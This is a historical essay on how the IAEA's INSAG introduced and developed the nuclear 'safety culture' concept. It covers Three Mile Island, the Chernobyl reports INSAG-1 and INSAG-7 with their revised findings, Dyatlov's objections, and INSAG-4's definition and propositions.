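# INSAG and the international spread of the nuclear safety culture concept

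## The IAEA, INSAG and nuclear safety before Chernobyl

Safety culture means the attitudes, habits and working arrangements that lead an organization to give safety the attention it needs. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4. Writers on aviation, chemical plants and railways have since adopted the term, as have people concerned about AI companies. When INSAG introduced it, the nuclear industry already had firm ideas about who is responsible for a reactor's safety and how to prevent accidents, and the new term had to fit alongside them.

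### Who answers for a reactor

The company that runs a nuclear plant has the main responsibility for its safety and delegates authority to the plant manager. The government passes the laws and sets up a regulator, a public body that licenses and inspects plants. INSAG-4 asked governments to give regulators enough staff, money and power, and to protect them from undue interference. Firms that design a reactor or make its parts are responsible for the quality of what they deliver.

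This division can go wrong when a regulator does too much. J.N. Sorensen, a senior fellow with the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety, surveyed research on safety culture in the NRC's *Safety Culture* (2002). Sorensen warned that regulation can do harm if it seems to move responsibility for safety from the operating company to the regulator.

No international body licenses reactors. The IAEA, an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, exists to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Its Statute, in force since 1957, allows it to set safety standards, which it applies to its own operations and to projects that use materials, equipment or services it has supplied. It applies them to anything else only if a state asks. Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, described this limit in the foreword to the IAEA's *The Safety of Nuclear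 Power* (1992): "States can only be advised, not relieved of this responsibility."

For a long time the agency did not even give much advice. In *New directions in nuclear safety* (1986), Morris Rosen, the director of its nuclear safety division, wrote that reactor safety at first belonged almost wholly to national programmes, while the agency kept to matters that plainly crossed borders, such as the transport of radioactive materials. In the early 1970s, as orders for new plants rose, it began a set of standards on siting, design, operation and quality assurance, which had grown to 60 documents by 1985. These standards were recommendations, and it was only after Chernobyl that the agency planned to have a group of experts consider whether some of them could become minimum rules that states might commit to.

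### Defence in depth

Engineers had designed reactors on the assumption that any single safeguard might fail. As early as 1952, American safety advisers accepted that they could not rule out a severe accident, and came to require certain plants to be housed in strong, leaktight buildings. Most countries with water-cooled reactors adopted the rule, though the Soviet Union and eastern Europe at first built theirs with only partial containment.

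The containment building became the outermost part of a wider strategy called defence in depth. The fuel itself, its metal cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment form four physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. INSAG's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1996) sets out five levels of equipment and procedure that protect these barriers, each backing up the one before it. The first is careful design and construction, which keep faults rare. The second is control systems that catch abnormal operation before it becomes an accident. The third is engineered safety systems, such as emergency core cooling, which deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw. The fourth is plans that staff follow to manage severe accidents beyond what the designers foresaw, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant.

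Defence in depth depends on its levels failing independently. A fire or a flood can disable several at once, so designers keep duplicate equipment apart. Bad management can have the same effect and is harder to isolate, because one company trains the staff, maintains the equipment and writes the procedures for every on-site level. By 1996 INSAG, with hindsight, counted safety culture among the conditions that all five levels need, along with quality assurance and suitably cautious design. The early version of defence in depth had three levels and dealt mainly with design margins, control systems and engineered safety features. Research on the engineering of plant safety had cost more than $5 billion worldwide by the early 1990s.

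### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, several pumps stopped in the secondary cooling circuit of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and the turbine shut down. Geoff Gill (2022) describes what followed in *The development of safety culture in the nuclear industry*. With less heat leaving the reactor, temperature and pressure rose in the primary circuit, the loop of water that cools the core. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as designed, and the protection system shut the reactor down. The pressure then fell, but the valve stuck open when it should have closed. Steam and then water escaped through it, and emergency pumps came on to replace the lost water.

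The control-room staff did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. They were watching the rising water level in the pressurizer, a tank on the primary circuit that holds the pressure steady. They had learned in training that this level was the only dependable sign of how much water the system held, and that they should do everything they could to stop the tank from filling, since they could not control the pressure if it was full. So they cut back the emergency water. Steam formed in the circuit, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the staff switched them off. The water around the core boiled away and part of the fuel melted.

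The containment building held almost all of the radioactive material that escaped from the core. In the IAEA's 1992 report, INSAG judged that the accident could hardly have injured anyone, though it frightened people over a wide area. It also noted that a well-known American study of reactor risk had ranked this type of accident among the more probable ones. In that sense, equipment analysts had anticipated it, but INSAG wrote that earlier safety work had not adequately covered the human element.

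American investigators had been blunter. A commission appointed by the President concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people rather than equipment. According to Gill, the commission found that after years without a serious accident, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction. Training focused on normal operation, and the control room was badly suited to an emergency. Similar accidents had happened before, but nobody had used them to write clear instructions for control-room staff. The commission also objected to the idea that complying with a huge body of regulations would guarantee safety. The NRC's own inquiry found that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems", and it accused the NRC of virtually ignoring operator training and the management of the companies it regulated.

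These findings affect what counts as human error. In its 1992 account, INSAG named mistakes by operating personnel as the immediate cause of the accident and said that they did not fully understand their plant. This is accurate but incomplete. The people in the control room did much of what they had been trained to do, so a good part of the fault lies with whoever designed the training and whoever failed to pass on the earlier warnings. In the same chapter, INSAG also named a failure of management as an underlying cause.

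The industry and its regulator both acted on the diagnosis. The electric utilities that owned and ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to foster excellence in plant operation. In 1980 the NRC began a programme in which its staff pooled their observations of each operating company's performance and management. INSAG later credited INPO and similar bodies with much of the recent improvement in safety, but gave no figures at that point to support this judgement.

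The accident and a levelling-off in orders for new reactors led IAEA officials to shift their attention from plant design and construction to operation. In 1983 the agency created Operational Safety Review Teams, each made up of ten to fifteen experienced people, often from other nuclear plants. A team spends two or three weeks at a site comparing its practices with successful ones elsewhere, but does not check whether the plant complies with national rules. Rosen hoped that good practice would spread by "spontaneous acceptance" rather than by administrative order. He lists nine missions before the Chernobyl accident, none of them to the Soviet Union. The first went to Ko-ri in South Korea in August 1983 and the last to Olkiluoto in Finland in March 1986.

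### INSAG

The agency established INSAG early in 1985, about a year before Chernobyl. Rosen describes a group of 13 safety specialists, whom the agency chose from a range of countries and from research, industry and regulation. By the time of INSAG-4 it had 14 members, with H.J.C. Kouts of the United States in the chair. That report opens with the group's four main functions:

- to provide a forum for exchanging information on nuclear safety issues of international significance;
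- to identify important current issues and draw conclusions from the IAEA's safety work and other information;
- to advise on issues that may need more exchange of information or more effort;
- to formulate, where possible, safety concepts that all countries can share.

INSAG's mandate allowed it to formulate concepts such as safety culture but gave it no power over anyone. In 1991 the IAEA classified its safety publications by cover colour. Silver "fundamentals" and red "standards" needed the approval of the Board of Governors, on which member states sit. INSAG's reports were in the purple category, for independent work by experts, which the Director General could issue on his own authority. A later Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote in the foreword to the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) that the agency had not asked member states to comment on the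 draft, that the Board had not adopted the report, and that it was not an IAEA safety standard. INSAG added that its principles were not regulatory requirements, but that it expected national and international practice to come to reflect them.

The group was also not neutral about nuclear power. In 1992 it described itself as "an advocacy group for safety in the use of nuclear energy" and concluded that there was no technically valid reason to reject a role for nuclear power in meeting the demand for electricity. Its members had spent years working on nuclear safety in their own countries, so they knew the plants well but were also judging the field in which they had made their careers.

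INSAG has changed its name twice while keeping its initials. Richard Meserve, then its chairman, and Kenneth Brockman of the IAEA explained the first change in *The New INSAG* (IAEA Bulletin, 2004). Some people had felt that a duty to advise only the agency limited the group, so the agency re-formed it as the International Nuclear Safety Group, which would also address regulators, industry, the media and the public. The agency has since restored "Advisory" to the name. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the group advises the Director General and has at most 18 members, who serve four-year terms and do not represent their governments or employers.

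### Culture and climate

The idea that an organization's beliefs affect its accidents is much older than INSAG. Sorensen's NRC survey traces it to the "domino theory" that the safety writer H.W. Heinrich developed in the 1930s, in which a social environment that favours accidents is the first of five dominoes to fall. The word "culture" entered the study of companies later. In 1982 Terrence Deal and Allen Kennedy published *Corporate Cultures*, partly to explain why a firm's formal structure often failed to account for how work got done. They defined culture as "the way we do things around here", a phrase they borrowed from a managing director of the consultancy McKinsey and one that writers on safety still repeat.

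Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the idea more structure in his 1985 book *Organizational Culture and Leadership*. He divided a culture into three levels, starting from the surface. The first is artefacts, which are things a visitor can see or hear, such as the layout of a control room, the written procedures and the way staff address a manager. The second is the values that members state, such as "safety comes first". The third is underlying assumptions, which members take for granted and seldom put into words. Schein thought these assumptions explain the other two levels and can contradict the stated values. The belief before Three Mile Island that plants were already safe enough is a fair example, because a company could hold it and still have a sincere safety policy.

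Safety climate is a narrower idea than culture. In 1980 the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar introduced a measure of it, a 40-item questionnaire that he tried out in 20 industrial organizations in Israel. It asked workers about matters such as how seriously management took safety. Climate is what employees say they perceive at a given time, so a researcher can score it, compare factories and repeat the survey a year later. Culture in Schein's sense includes beliefs that employees may not know they hold, which a questionnaire can miss altogether. For example, if everyone at a plant assumed that a core could not melt, their answers to a survey might be reassuring.

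According to Sorensen, INSAG's publications refer to neither the anthropological nor the organizational literature on culture, and INSAG did not try to connect "safety culture" with "culture" as other people used the word.

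## How the term arose in the Chernobyl reports, 1986 to 1992

INSAG wrote its 1986 report on Chernobyl in one week, relying mostly on what Soviet experts told it. In 1992 it withdrew several of the accusations in that report. It kept the phrase "safety culture", but by then applied it to designers and regulators as well as to the people who ran the plant.

### The accident

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a type of reactor in which graphite blocks slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Water boils in vertical tubes inside the graphite, and the steam drives the turbines. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and makes still more steam. Engineers call this a positive void effect, the "voids" being the steam bubbles. At full power, the slowing effect of hotter fuel outweighed it. Below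 about a fifth of full power, according to the 1986 account, the void effect was stronger, and any rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

On 25 April 1986 the staff began to reduce power for routine maintenance and planned to run a test during the reduction. When a plant loses its outside electricity supply, its emergency diesel generators need some time to start. The test was to show that a turbine still spinning after the loss of its steam could power an emergency cooling pump for 40 to 50 seconds. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage dropped too fast. Electrical specialists directed the test, and because they regarded it as purely electrical, they paid little attention to its possible effect on the reactor.

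The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually cited as INSAG-1, contains a minute-by-minute chronology. The test programme called for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts, out of a full 3,200. The grid controller asked the plant to stay at half power for about nine hours, so it resumed reducing power only late in the evening. At 00:28 on 26 April, as the control-room staff switched from one automatic control system to another, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core and made it hard to raise the power again. The staff pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. By 01:00 they had the reactor steady at 200 megawatts, and they decided to run the test at that level.

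At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main cooling pumps drew their electricity from the turbine and slowed down with it, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. At 01:23:40 the shift foreman ordered a shutdown, and a staff member pressed the button that sends the control rods into the core. Alarms for high and fast-rising power followed three seconds later. Soviet scientists calculated that within another second the reactor had reached a hundred times full power. The fuel broke into fragments, and the resulting burst of steam ruptured the pressure tubes and threw the cover plate off the reactor. By early September, 31 plant and emergency workers had died.

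The shutdown itself probably added to the surge. A length of graphite hung below each control rod and kept water out of the space the rod left when the staff raised it. With the rod fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite, at the bottom of the core. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod got there. The rods took 18 seconds to descend fully. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a "scram", and this effect became known as positive scram. Nobody had told INSAG about it in 1986, but the group described it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7.

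### One week in Vienna

The Soviet government sent the IAEA a 382-page report before the review meeting. Experts who had read it described it to the Los Angeles Times, which published *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* in August 1986, two days before the meeting opened. The Soviet report emphasized the negligence of the control-room staff, but it also listed changes to the other RBMK reactors, including more and longer control rods and richer fuel. Listing these changes amounted to an admission that the design had contributed to the accident. The experts who spoke to the newspaper still mainly blamed people. An IAEA safety analyst said that the accident "certainly was human error".

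More than 500 experts from 62 countries and 21 international organizations attended the meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. Valery Legasov, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, presented his government's account. The audience had not expected so much openness and responded with hundreds of written questions.

INSAG had from 30 August to 5 September to write its report, because Hans Blix wanted it in time for the Board of Governors in September. Experts chosen by the agency wrote the technical parts, INSAG reviewed them, and several Soviet experts stayed on to answer questions. The report drew on the Soviet documents and what the delegation had added in person. INSAG warned that it would be surprised if such a hasty report proved correct in every detail, but it called the Soviet account of events "entirely plausible".

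In INSAG-7, the group admitted that it had not tried to work out alternative explanations in its earlier report. It had also lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules that the staff had supposedly broken were sensible for that reactor. One of those rules, a ban on running for long below 700 MW(th), turned out not to exist, and INSAG had heard of it only by word of mouth during the week it drafted the earlier report.

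### What INSAG wrote in 1986

The phrase "safety culture" occurs in three passages of INSAG-1: the executive summary, the conclusions and the recommendations. The conclusions contain the fullest version, under a heading that declares a need for a "safety culture" in all operating nuclear power plants. INSAG placed the root cause of the accident in "the so-called 'human element'" and drew three practical lessons from it:

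- Staff need training that gives them a good understanding of the reactor, including practice on simulators that can reproduce severe accidents.
- People inside and outside the company should audit the plant, above all to prevent the complacency that comes with routine.
- Everyone at the plant should remain aware that any departure from procedure may affect safety.

INSAG also wanted one senior member of the operating staff to have complete authority over the safety of the plant. It wrote that formal procedures "must be supplemented by the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'". It described this as "a reinforcement process" to be used alongside the necessary disciplinary measures. In its recommendations, INSAG asked the IAEA to help countries create such a culture in plant operation by training and qualifying their control-room staff.

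INSAG said little else about safety culture and did not define it. A separate chapter on unresolved safety issues helps explain some of what it meant by "reinforcement". There, INSAG asked how a plant could get its staff to support the procedures, and observed that people need positive reinforcement of good performance as well as discipline. It added that the most effective methods might differ between national cultures. Together, the passages suggest that safety culture was a fairly modest idea in 1986: encouraging staff to understand and respect the rules, rather than only punishing them for violations.

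In 1986, INSAG also applied the concept to a limited group, the control-room staff, whose errors and violations it then considered the major factors in the accident. It criticised the reactor's design as well, but under a separate heading, on defence in depth. There it wrote that automatic systems must act as soon as a plant is in serious danger, and that Chernobyl's shutdown system had not met this requirement.

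Later writers have often credited INSAG-1 with a definition of safety culture that actually comes from INSAG-4, published in 1991. Sophia's *what is safety culture*, a page of teaching material, attributes to INSAG-1 the definition that begins "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals", but cites INSAG-4 directly below it. A web page hosted by EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, makes the same mistake. In the foreword to INSAG-4, Blix wrote that the earlier reports had left the meaning of the term "open to interpretation". The error matters because the 1991 definition covers organizations as well as individuals. Readers who date it to 1986 will suppose that INSAG saw Chernobyl as an organizational failure, when its main complaint was about the people on shift.

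### INSAG-3 and the first attempt at a meaning

In INSAG-1, the group had asked for help in writing a self-contained statement of basic safety principles for all types of reactor. This became *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, or INSAG-3, which the IAEA issued in March 1988 and presented at a symposium on severe accidents in Sorrento, Italy. The group called the concept of a safety culture "crucial" in the introduction and made it one of the fundamental principles of management. A term from an accident report was now part of a general set of principles for running any nuclear plant.

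INSAG-3 also gave the group's first explanation of the phrase, which INSAG-4 later quoted. Safety culture meant "the personal dedication and accountability of all individuals engaged in any activity" that bears on the safety of a plant. Its key element was "an all pervading safety thinking", which INSAG expected to produce a questioning attitude, a guard against complacency, a commitment to excellence, and a sense of responsibility in both individuals and the company.

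Since 1986, the phrase had widened to cover everyone whose work affects safety, including designers and builders. It also now included a questioning attitude, whereas in 1986 INSAG had mostly wanted staff to understand procedures and not depart from them. Such an attitude might have led someone at Chernobyl to ask why a turbine test had to go ahead on a reactor that was so hard to control. But this was still an account of personal virtues, with corporate responsibility at the end of the list as something that safety thinking would encourage.

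INSAG-3 is easy to misread because it describes practices as though they were already in use. When the IAEA published a revised edition in 1999, the group explained that it had written the original this way to describe how a well-managed plant works. A sentence saying that everyone at a plant is dedicated to safety was therefore an aim, not a finding about any actual plant.

The IAEA asked for reactions and received more than 56 sets of comments from 25 countries, which INSAG reviewed in February 1989. *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, an article in that year's *IAEA Bulletin*, summarised them. Most were favourable. Some critics worried that readers would interpret the principles subjectively, or questioned whether INSAG should appear to prescribe how companies organize their management. INSAG was disappointed that others doubted the document would be much use to countries with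 established nuclear programmes. Safety culture drew numerous comments. INSAG was already studying it as part of its work on plant operation and now decided to extend the study beyond the plant. This work led to INSAG-4.

### How the 1986 account came apart

The challenge to INSAG-1 came from inside the Soviet Union. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, had joined the Soviet nuclear regulator. In an interview with the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he recalled telling the regulator's chairman in 1989 that he and his colleagues had information contradicting Legasov's report. The chairman warned him about the political consequences and then put him in charge of a commission.

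The organizations that designed the reactor refused to hand over its records, but Steinberg's team found them among the evidence from the criminal case. The Supreme Court kept this evidence in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. The team also obtained the data from the plant's computer, which specialists had decoded on a similar machine at another power station.

Steinberg also said that the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow laboratory responsible for the RBMK's science, examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and kept only one, the combination of descending control rods and the void effect. The institute then prepared the report that Legasov gave in Vienna, which left this explanation out. Steinberg guessed that the ministry in charge of the reactor's designers had persuaded the government to protect the reputation of the Soviet nuclear industry. This is one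 man's account, and he had fought the institute for its records, but it is consistent with Soviet experts acknowledging positive scram only in 1987, after Western analysts had apparently been the first to propose it in public.

INSAG printed the commission's findings as an annex to INSAG-7, along with a second Soviet report, and went back over its own accusations.

| What INSAG alleged in 1986 | What INSAG concluded in 1992 |
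|---|---|
| The staff ran the reactor below 700 MW(th), against the rules. | Withdrawn. No such rule existed, though INSAG thought there should have been one. |
| They isolated the emergency core cooling system, against the rules. | Withdrawn in part. The chief engineer had approved the step, but the system stayed off for far longer than the test needed. |
| A mistake by the staff let the power fall to 30 MW(th). | Withdrawn. Soviet investigators did not know the cause. |
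| They blocked an automatic shutdown that "would have saved the reactor". | Withdrawn. Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor. |
| They disabled the shutdown signals for steam pressure and water level. | Largely withdrawn. The Soviet commission did not blame them over the pressure signal, and one of the two levels of water protection still worked. |
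| They ran the main pumps beyond approved flow rates. | Upheld for the pumps that exceeded their limits. No document forbade running all eight at once. |
| They left too few control rods in the core. | Upheld, but for different reasons. |

The charge about the control rods shows how much the account of the accident had changed. The rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, and the staff let it fall well below that. They thought the reserve helped them keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that a smaller reserve made the void effect stronger, or that fully raised rods could add power on their way down. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the figure during the critical part of the test.

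Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered positive scram, the fault in the rods, in 1983, three years before the accident. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and promised to change the design, but made no changes. The design organization also said it would restrict how far staff could withdraw the rods, but never did. INSAG wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten", and that many people had believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. It called it "reprehensible" that the fault had gone uncorrected for so long. An earlier accident, at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, had also exposed weaknesses in the RBMK, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused it.

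The group still called the control-room staff's critical actions "most ill judged". It objected most to their changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping to think, when they could not reach the planned power. It also stated that it was not retracting INSAG-1 as a whole.

### A wider meaning

INSAG-7 concluded that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture" throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. The deficiency affected design, construction and regulation "to no lesser extent" than operation. The regulator lacked independence and could not enforce its rules or resist the pressure to produce electricity. The authorities approved the RBMK although it failed to meet many Soviet design requirements.

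The discovery at Ignalina, the warning to other plants and the failure to make changes are all on record, and are easier to document than a control-room crew's state of mind. In his interview, Steinberg gave the kind of explanation that "safety culture" seems to require. He said the ministry behind the RBMK was immune to outside criticism, which led to "self-confidence and even arrogance". The Soviet Union also wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas, and its factories could make parts for the RBMK more easily than the large steel vessels that another type of reactor needed. In his view, economics always took priority over safety when the two conflicted.

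INSAG-7 also applied the phrase to the roughly 11 hours during which the staff ran the reactor at half power with the emergency cooling system switched off. INSAG believed that this had no effect on the accident, and it accepted that the chief engineer had approved isolating the system for the test. It still cited the episode as a sign of "an absence of safety culture". The term therefore allowed the group to keep criticising conduct after part of the formal charge no longer held. This makes some sense, since people can follow every rule and still be careless. But INSAG had not explained in 1986 how an outsider could check for a missing safety culture, as they could for a broken rule.

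In 1992, INSAG also made its 1986 report, INSAG-1, sound fuller and more definite about safety culture than it was. It described criticism of a lack of safety culture as "a major component" of INSAG-1, and said that it had coined the term for "the safety regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant". By then the group had published INSAG-4, which traced safety culture up to national law and management policy, and it was reading the 1986 report with that later account in mind.

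### Dyatlov's objection

Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, thought that even the revised account was wrong. He had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room on the night of the accident. He survived burns and an often fatal radiation dose, then spent almost four years in prison. He went through INSAG-7 almost paragraph by paragraph in an article published in Nuclear Engineering International in September 1995.

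Dyatlov wrote that he had chosen the figure of 700 MW(th) in the test programme himself, and that it had nothing to do with reactor safety. He had expected to test some steam valves first, which needed a lot of power, and had simply written that level down. INSAG had said that running the reactor below 700 MW(th) should have been banned. Dyatlov replied that the reactor could have exploded at that level too, and that a properly designed reactor would need no such ban. He also denied that the staff had settled for 200 MW(th) because they could get no higher, and said he had chosen that level because it was enough for the test.

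Dyatlov's main point was that the rods caused the accident during the shutdown, rather than worsening one that had already begun. INSAG had written that the rods "may well have been the decisive contributory factor" in a surge whose origin it could not establish for certain. According to Dyatlov, the work had finished and the control room was calm when someone pressed the button to turn the reactor off, and there was no surge until the rods moved.

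Dyatlov accepted one fault, that the reserve of control rods had fallen to the equivalent of eight when the minimum was 15, so the staff had seven rods "on their conscience". But he calculated that those seven had raised the void effect by only 0.14 percentage points, when the design and the state of the fuel had already brought it to 2.5 to 3 per cent. He also rejected INSAG's suggestion that water had begun to boil near the bottom of the core, and its speculation that the pumps might have failed. He valued the facts in the two Soviet annexes but thought INSAG's own chapters could serve no useful purpose.

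Dyatlov was defending himself, and some of his claims are more convincing than others. His account of the choice of 200 MW(th), for example, is weakened by the 1986 chronology, which indicates that the reactor had no reserve left to raise the power further. His account of the shutdown has better support. Steinberg, who had led an official inquiry and had not been on shift, also said that the staff pressed the button because the test was over, and that the alarms began only afterwards. INSAG replied, in effect, that the exact trigger did not matter, since any of several defects could have destroyed the reactor. That is a reasonable view for engineers who want to prevent another accident, but it was less satisfactory for Dyatlov, who had gone to prison over Chernobyl.

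INSAG first presented safety culture as a cure for rule-breaking in the control room. If Dyatlov and Steinberg are right, that argument rested largely on a misunderstanding of what had happened. The broader argument in INSAG-7, published in 1992, is stronger because it depends on what designers and officials did with the warnings they received. But Steinberg observed that INSAG-7 circulated mainly among specialists and that the press took little interest, so most people remember the story of reckless staff.

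### Who coined the term

INSAG said in 1992 that it had coined the term. Other writers mostly agree, though some are more cautious. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body RSSB, says the term first emerged after the IAEA's initial report on Chernobyl. Guldenmund (2006), a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, wrote only that the term "apparently was first mentioned" after the 1986 review meeting.

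Neither cites an earlier use. This is only weak evidence that INSAG coined the term, since "safety" and "culture" are common words that someone may well have combined before. Related expressions existed. Zohar had been measuring "safety climate" since 1980, and RSSB's list of safety culture definitions includes "a safety ethic", which it attributes to a writer named Wert in 1986, the same year as INSAG-1. The quotation marks around "safety culture" in INSAG-1 could indicate either a new coinage or a borrowed phrase, and INSAG also put them around "human element", which was hardly new. The documents do support the view that INSAG brought the phrase into general use. Blix noted in INSAG-4 that it had appeared more and more often in writing on nuclear safety since the group's first reports.

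It is not known who proposed the term. INSAG issued its reports as a group, and INSAG-1, INSAG-4 and INSAG-7 do not credit the term to any individual. Outside experts, IAEA staff and members of the Soviet delegation also took part in the drafting in Vienna, so the person who suggested it may not have been a member of INSAG.

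## What INSAG-4 says safety culture is

Readers of INSAG-3 had asked for a definition of "safety culture" clear enough to check whether a particular plant had one. INSAG answered with INSAG-4, a short report mainly for senior managers, which the IAEA published in February 1991. The group admitted that earlier studies had not fully explored the idea and that there was no agreement on what it meant. INSAG-4 offered a definition, two further propositions, a description of how a sound organization works and a long list of questions.

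### The definition

INSAG-4 defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and ..." which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant receive "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG said it had worded the definition carefully.

An "assembly" is a collection, so a plant can have some parts of a safety culture and lack others. It might train people well but learn poorly from mistakes. INSAG gave no weights for combining strengths and weaknesses into an overall verdict. "Characteristics and attitudes" covers how a company is organized, such as who reports to whom, as well as how its people think. "Organizations and individuals" corrects the emphasis of INSAG-3, which had begun with personal dedication. Under the new wording, a conscientious shift crew is not enough if the company gives it bad instructions.

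The definition also requires that safety issues actually get attention. If everyone at a plant cares about safety but the company overlooks a serious fault, its safety culture has failed in that respect.

The phrases "overriding priority" and "warranted by their significance" are in tension. An overriding priority comes before everything else, however small the issue and however expensive the remedy, while attention in proportion to significance may mean very little for a small issue. A worn label on a spare valve and a crack in a cooling pipe both affect safety, but no company would shut down a reactor over the label. The most sensible reading is that the overriding priority is to give each issue proper attention. On this reading, a company must never let production stop it from finding out how serious a problem is, but its response depends on what it finds.

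INSAG did not say this explicitly, but much of INSAG-4 fits this reading. The group wanted regulators to accept that some risk always remains, and to have a predictable way of handling questions that involve both safety and cost. Elsewhere the wording is inconsistent. One paragraph gives safety "the utmost priority", overriding production if necessary. A later one makes the much weaker claim that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives".

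In *Some Cultural Flavors of Safety Culture*, a 1995 conference paper from the Technical Research Centre of Finland, Wahlström objected that the concept stressed safety too much and balancing it against economy too little. He pointed out that a financially healthy plant can afford more improvements. The objection is partly fair. INSAG wanted managers to discuss with their staff how they resolve apparent conflicts between safety and cost, but offered no method for doing so.

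The definition also leaves open who decides how significant an issue is. The Soviet specialists who thought the fault in the RBMK's control rods would never matter could have said in good faith that it was getting the attention it warranted. INSAG's partial remedy was for plants to consult safety analyses regularly when making decisions, including studies that estimate how probable different accidents are, but this helps only if the analyses cover the relevant accident.

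INSAG-4's wording is still used, with small changes. Energoatom, which runs Ukraine's nuclear plants, has a close version on its website and cites a 2024 regulation as the source. In its English text, safety problems have "a higher priority" rather than an overriding one, though translation may explain the difference.

### Three propositions

INSAG called the definition its first proposition and concluded from it that safety culture involves both attitude and structure. A manager cannot create a safety culture just by telling people to be careful, or just by improving the organization chart.

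INSAG's second proposition is that attitudes, though intangible, "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", which an assessor can use to judge those attitudes. For example, an assessor can't see a questioning attitude but can find out whether staff report problems and how quickly managers deal with them. INSAG-4 presents this link as a starting point and cites no research to support it. Schein's work on organizations gives a reason for caution, since he thought that what people take for granted could contradict the values they state. A company can, for instance, publish an excellent safety policy that nobody uses.

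According to the third proposition, good practices are necessary but not enough if people carry them out mechanically. For example, a technician who ticks every box on a checklist without looking at the gauges learns nothing about the plant. INSAG wanted people to do this work with "alertness, due thought and full knowledge", to use judgement, and to feel accountable for the result.

The third proposition makes the second harder to apply, because careful and mechanical work can leave identical paperwork, and an assessor who looks only at records may be unable to tell them apart. INSAG therefore had assessors talk to people. Its questions include whether staff can give examples of what the safety policy means, which is harder for someone who has merely signed it, and whether managers can name changes that resulted from a safety review.

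### Policy, managers and individuals

INSAG-4 divides safety culture into two parts: the framework that management sets up and the way staff respond to it. It describes the framework at the levels of policy and managers, then turns to individuals. Like INSAG-3, it describes good practices as though they were already in use.

National law comes first at the policy level. Within a company, the first step is a written safety statement that goes to all staff and publicly commits senior management to safety. The company then needs clear lines of authority and as few handovers between groups as possible. A large company also has an internal unit that oversees safety at its plants and reports to senior management. The company needs enough experienced people to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure", and enough money for their training and equipment.

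The last requirement on the policy list is self-regulation, meaning that an organization regularly reviews its own practices, such as how it appoints staff or approves design changes. INSAG wanted these reviews to involve competent people from outside the normal chain of command and not to look like a search for someone to punish. It also wanted the most senior managers to show personal commitment, for example by making nuclear safety an important item at board meetings.

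INSAG-4 makes managers responsible for putting policy into practice. They should define each person's responsibilities in enough detail to avoid gaps and overlaps, and make sure people understand their colleagues' duties too. They should keep procedures clear and up to date, supervise the work and insist on good order. They should also arrange audits of training, appointments and working methods, preferably with help from outside experts.

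INSAG expected training to explain the reasons behind procedures, why people's duties matter and what a mistake could lead to. Otherwise, people might do the wrong thing "out of lack of comprehension of the risks involved". This was one of the more important requirements in INSAG-4, given what the staff at Chernobyl had not known about their reactor.

INSAG wanted managers to praise good safety attitudes and, where possible, reward them tangibly. It also wanted bonuses not to depend on electricity output alone. Steinberg's commission reported in INSAG-7 that the Soviet system of incentives and penalties had instead encouraged staff to choose production when it conflicted with safety. The commission wrote in 1991 that most Soviet nuclear plants still used this system.

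INSAG wanted managers to treat errors mainly as experience to learn from, and to help people report and correct their own. Managers should still discipline staff for repeated failings or gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages "the concealment of errors". Much of what a company knows about its weak points comes from people who admit mistakes, including mistakes that did no harm. If they lose a bonus or a job for admitting one, they will keep quiet, and managers may mistake the drop in reports for an improvement.

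INSAG did not define gross negligence, so an employee deciding whether to report a mistake still has to guess how a manager will classify it. E.R. Frederick, an American operator whom the Soviet commission quoted, is one example of what openness can bring. He had made wrong decisions during the Three Mile Island accident. The authorities did not prosecute him, and in 1988 he published an account of what he wished he had done differently.

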